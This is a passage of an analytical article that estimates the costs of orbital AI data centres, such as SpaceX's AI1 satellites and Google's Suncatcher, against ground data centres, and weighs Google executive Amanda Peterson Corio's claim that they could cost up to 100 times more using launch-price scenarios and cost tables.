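Musk has the largest stake. He already owns shares in SpaceX, and the company has promised him up to 302 million more if it delivers 100 terawatts of data centres a year beyond Earth, according to Nishball and colleagues. That target is a thousand times the company's long-term goal, so the award gives him little reason to exaggerate what will happen by 2028. His existing shares give him a stronger reason, because his forecasts affect their price.

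### Google's "up to 100 times"

Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data center energy, told a conference in California that data centres in space could cost up to 100 times as much as those on Earth. She advised, "Let's explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial." The Information's *Google Energy Chief* first reported her remarks.

TechRadar's account gives no calculation behind the number. It is also unclear whether Corio meant construction or lifetime costs, and whether she was using today's prices or future ones. Her main argument was that the United States has enough power, and that the real obstacles to building data centres on Earth are permits and the studies a utility must complete before it connects a new site. Corio is an authority on those subjects, but her job gives her no particular expertise in the price of satellites.

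Investors took the figure literally anyway. Jim Chanos, a short seller, who profits when share prices fall, calculated that it meant $5 trillion per gigawatt. The investment site TIKR applied it to the finance chief's claim of a one-year payback and concluded that orbital computing could take a century to pay for itself, or a decade at a tenth of Corio's figure. Both periods are longer than the likely lifespan of AI1 satellites, which are unlikely to last much more than five years.

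Corio was criticising a company in which Google has an interest. Google's parent, Alphabet, owned 6.11% of SpaceX at the end of 2025, and Google has reportedly discussed launching future Suncatcher satellites with SpaceX.

Musk does not seem to have answered her directly. On 8 November he endorsed a story that Google's co-founder Larry Page had said "five nines", or 99.999%, when asked what share of computing would end up in space. "Larry Page has made many accurate predictions and this is one of them", Musk wrote, as quoted in EconoTimes' *Musk Backs Secondhand Page Claim as Google Tests Orbital AI* (2026). The story is second-hand, has no date attached, and doesn't bear on 2028 or on cost.

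### Google's launch-price threshold

Google's researchers are more hopeful than Corio, but about a later date. The Suncatcher team estimates that launch prices would have to fall below $200 per kilogram by 2035 for its plan to make sense, according to Scientific American. The team believes orbital computing could become economical by then, Semafor reported, though its leader, Travis Beals, said there was "no certainty". On the day the prototype flew, Beals told NPR he did not expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than on the ground within five years.

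The $200 threshold compares the yearly cost of launching and running a satellite with the electricity bill of a data centre on the ground, according to the website anintent. AI1's figures give much the same answer. At 2.1 tonnes for 120 kW, each kilowatt of computing weighs 17.9 kg:

**17.9 kg × $200 ÷ 5 years = about $710 per kilowatt a year**

Nishball and colleagues assume that electricity on Earth costs 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that cooling and other overheads add 35%, and that the computers draw 80% of their full power on average. That comes to about $820 per kilowatt a year. Launching an AI1 would therefore cost slightly less than powering the same computers on Earth if the launch price were $200 per kilogram, and nearly nine times as much as powering them if it were $2,000.

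However, electricity is less than a tenth of the cost of computing on the ground, and the comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite. Reaching $200 would remove one large disadvantage of orbit, but computing there would still cost more than on Earth.

Starship could also reach Google's price threshold long before it flew often enough to meet Musk's forecast. Google's analysis assumes about 180 Starship flights a year, according to anintent. With 100-tonne payloads, that many flights could launch only about 1 GW of AI1s a year, or 0.08 GW a month.

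### What launch adds to the cost of a gigawatt

At Musk's 100 kW per tonne, a gigawatt of satellites would weigh 10,000 tonnes. The table shows the estimated cost of launching that mass and the larger masses that other estimates imply.

| Satellite | Mass per gigawatt | At $100 per kg | At $200 per kg | At $500 per kg | At $2,000 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's 100 kW per tonne | 10,000 tonnes | $1 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion |
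| AI1 at 2.1 tonnes | 17,900 tonnes | $1.8 billion | $3.6 billion | $8.9 billion | $36 billion |
| Forethought's slow scenario | 41,100 tonnes | $4.1 billion | $8.2 billion | $21 billion | $82 billion |
| Turyshev's satellite at 5 tonnes | 50,000 tonnes | $5 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion | $100 billion |

Cape Fear Advisors calculated from SpaceX's spending that the company pays roughly $22.5–34.5 billion for each gigawatt of data centre capacity on Earth. Launching a gigawatt of AI1s would cost 10 to 16% of that at $200 per kilogram, but more than the whole ground data centre at $2,000 per kilogram.

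Today's launch prices are near the right-hand column. Forethought uses $1,500 per kilogram, and anintent quotes $1,500 to $2,900. Starship should be much cheaper once SpaceX can reuse it. Forethought assumes that a complete Starship costs $90 million to build and $5 million to fly. If both stages fly ten times, each flight costs about $14 million, or $93 per kilogram with a 150-tonne payload.

The current Starship carries less, probably 60 tonnes to a dawn–dusk orbit, so the same $14 million works out at $233 per kilogram, slightly above Google's threshold. If each booster flew ten times but each Ship only twice, the cost would be about $430 per kilogram. These are SpaceX's own costs, and the company would presumably charge Google or Starcloud more. For the first year or two of AI1 launches, $500 per kilogram seems a reasonable allowance.

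### Satellites, repairs and short lives

Nishball and colleagues priced a 30.5 kW cluster of 16 Nvidia processors, built in 2026, for both places. Scaled up to a gigawatt, their figures are:

| | In orbit | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | $32 billion | $32 billion |
| Launch | $52 billion | |
| Rest of the satellite, or building and power | $49 billion | $13 billion |
| **Total, rounded** | **$134 billion** | **$45 billion** |

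Building in orbit therefore costs three times as much as building on Earth. Monthly costs are 3.6 times as high, mainly because the satellite lasts five years and the building lasts 15. Investors would also want a higher return from an untried business, which is 15% a year in the model instead of 10.3%. After adding a 20% allowance for processors that nobody can repair, and 5% of working time lost to radiation faults, each usable processor costs $10.91 an hour in orbit and $2.49 on Earth, a difference of 4.4 times.

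At $250 per kilogram, the price SpaceX envisages for Starship, launching this cluster would cost about $8 billion per gigawatt instead of $52 billion. The total would still be about $90 billion, twice the cost on Earth, because of the cost of the satellite itself.

Forethought is far more optimistic about that part. Its totals cover five years and include the cost of replacing infrastructure left idle by failed chips.

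| Data centre | Cost per gigawatt over five years |
|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, on-site solar and gas | $36.8 billion |
| Earth, off-grid with full battery backup | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

In the $250 case, computers cost $25.6 billion. Launch costs about $14 billion if the satellites are as heavy as in the slow scenario and SpaceX launches 38% extra to make up for failures. That leaves only about $8 billion for panels, radiators and everything else. SemiAnalysis puts those items at $49 billion, six times as much. This gap explains most of the difference between the two estimates of future costs.

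For AI1, the two figures would mean about $6 million and $1 million per satellite, excluding the computers. SemiAnalysis priced a small satellite with 2026 technology, while Forethought assumed Starlink-style mass production. Forethought's approach suits SpaceX better because the company mass-produces satellites, but nobody has yet built AI1's radiator or its lightweight computers in quantity. A middle guess is $20 billion per gigawatt, or $2.4 million per satellite.

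Adding $32 billion for computers and $9 billion for launching AI1s at $500 per kilogram would bring the cost of a gigawatt in orbit to about $61 billion in 2028, about a third more than on Earth. But with chips failing at 9% a year, five years in orbit would give only four years' worth of full output, so each year of full output would cost about $15 billion. That is nearly twice the cost on Earth, which is about $8 billion a year when SemiAnalysis's ground costs are spread over the lives of the computers and buildings, and electricity and upkeep are added.

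### What it would take to reach 100 times

Even much worse assumptions don't reach Corio's figure. Suppose launches cost $2,900 per kilogram, satellites provide only 17 kW per tonne, as in Turyshev's worst case, and their hardware costs twice SemiAnalysis's estimate. A gigawatt would then cost about $300 billion to put in orbit, nearly seven times as much as on Earth. If the satellites also lasted half as long as planned, the factor would rise to 13.

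The satellites might also do less work. Laser links between them are much slower than data-centre cables, so Forethought expects orbital computers to run finished AI models but not to train the largest ones. If operators could sell only half of the satellites' time, the factor would reach 27.

Hand-built hardware would have to account for the remaining gap. The International Space Station's radiators cost $340–500 million and can shed 70 kW of heat, according to Nishball and colleagues. At that price, radiators alone would cost $5–7 trillion per gigawatt, more than 100 times the cost of a complete data centre on Earth.

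Corio's figure might also be about right for a single small test satellite. A kilowatt of AI computing costs about $45,000 on the ground, so 100 times that is $4.5 million, a believable price for building and launching something like the Suncatcher prototype. Whether or not she had that in mind, the figure is a poor guide to the cost of satellites that SpaceX would make by the thousand.

### Would anyone pay?

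At today's rents, orbital computing could make money even though it costs more. If SpaceX can charge $30–50 billion a year per gigawatt, a $61 billion investment in orbit would pay for itself in one to two and a half years. This assumes customers would pay as much for computers less suited to training.

Rents will probably fall as more capacity opens. Wang calculates that Morgan Stanley's forecast implies rents of less than $12 billion a year per gigawatt by 2030. A satellite that delivers four years' worth of full output would then earn at most $48 billion per gigawatt, and its owner would lose money. A data centre on Earth could still make a modest profit.

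The newsletter Macro Notes makes the best case for paying more to go to orbit, arguing that space is available even though it isn't cheap. It notes that about 2,300 GW of projects are waiting for connections to the American grid, and that developers have completed only 13% of such projects in the past.

But a developer can also avoid the queue by building a power plant on site. Nishball and colleagues estimate that such a site costs $15–20 billion per gigawatt, excluding the computers, compared with $12–15 billion for one on the grid. The extra cost is therefore at most $8 billion, whereas going to orbit in 2028 would add about $16 billion, and the satellites would wear out sooner. This gives companies good reason to build gas plants first, as long as they can get turbines and permits.

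SpaceX might choose orbit anyway, to gain experience and establish itself before any rival has a comparable rocket. Forethought thinks this could justify losing money at first. But adding 4 GW in December 2028 would cost about $240 billion, more than the $197 billion analysts expect SpaceX to invest in the whole year. Even adding 1 GW that month would take nearly a third of the year's expected investment.

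Other companies could supply much of the money. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to help finance SpaceX's purchases on the ground, and Nvidia could do the same for orbit. If customers bought their own computers and paid SpaceX to fly them, SpaceX's share of the cost would fall to about $29 billion per gigawatt, or $116 billion for the 4 GW. They would have to order most of the computers by mid-2028, when the first AI1 would have been in orbit for less than a year.
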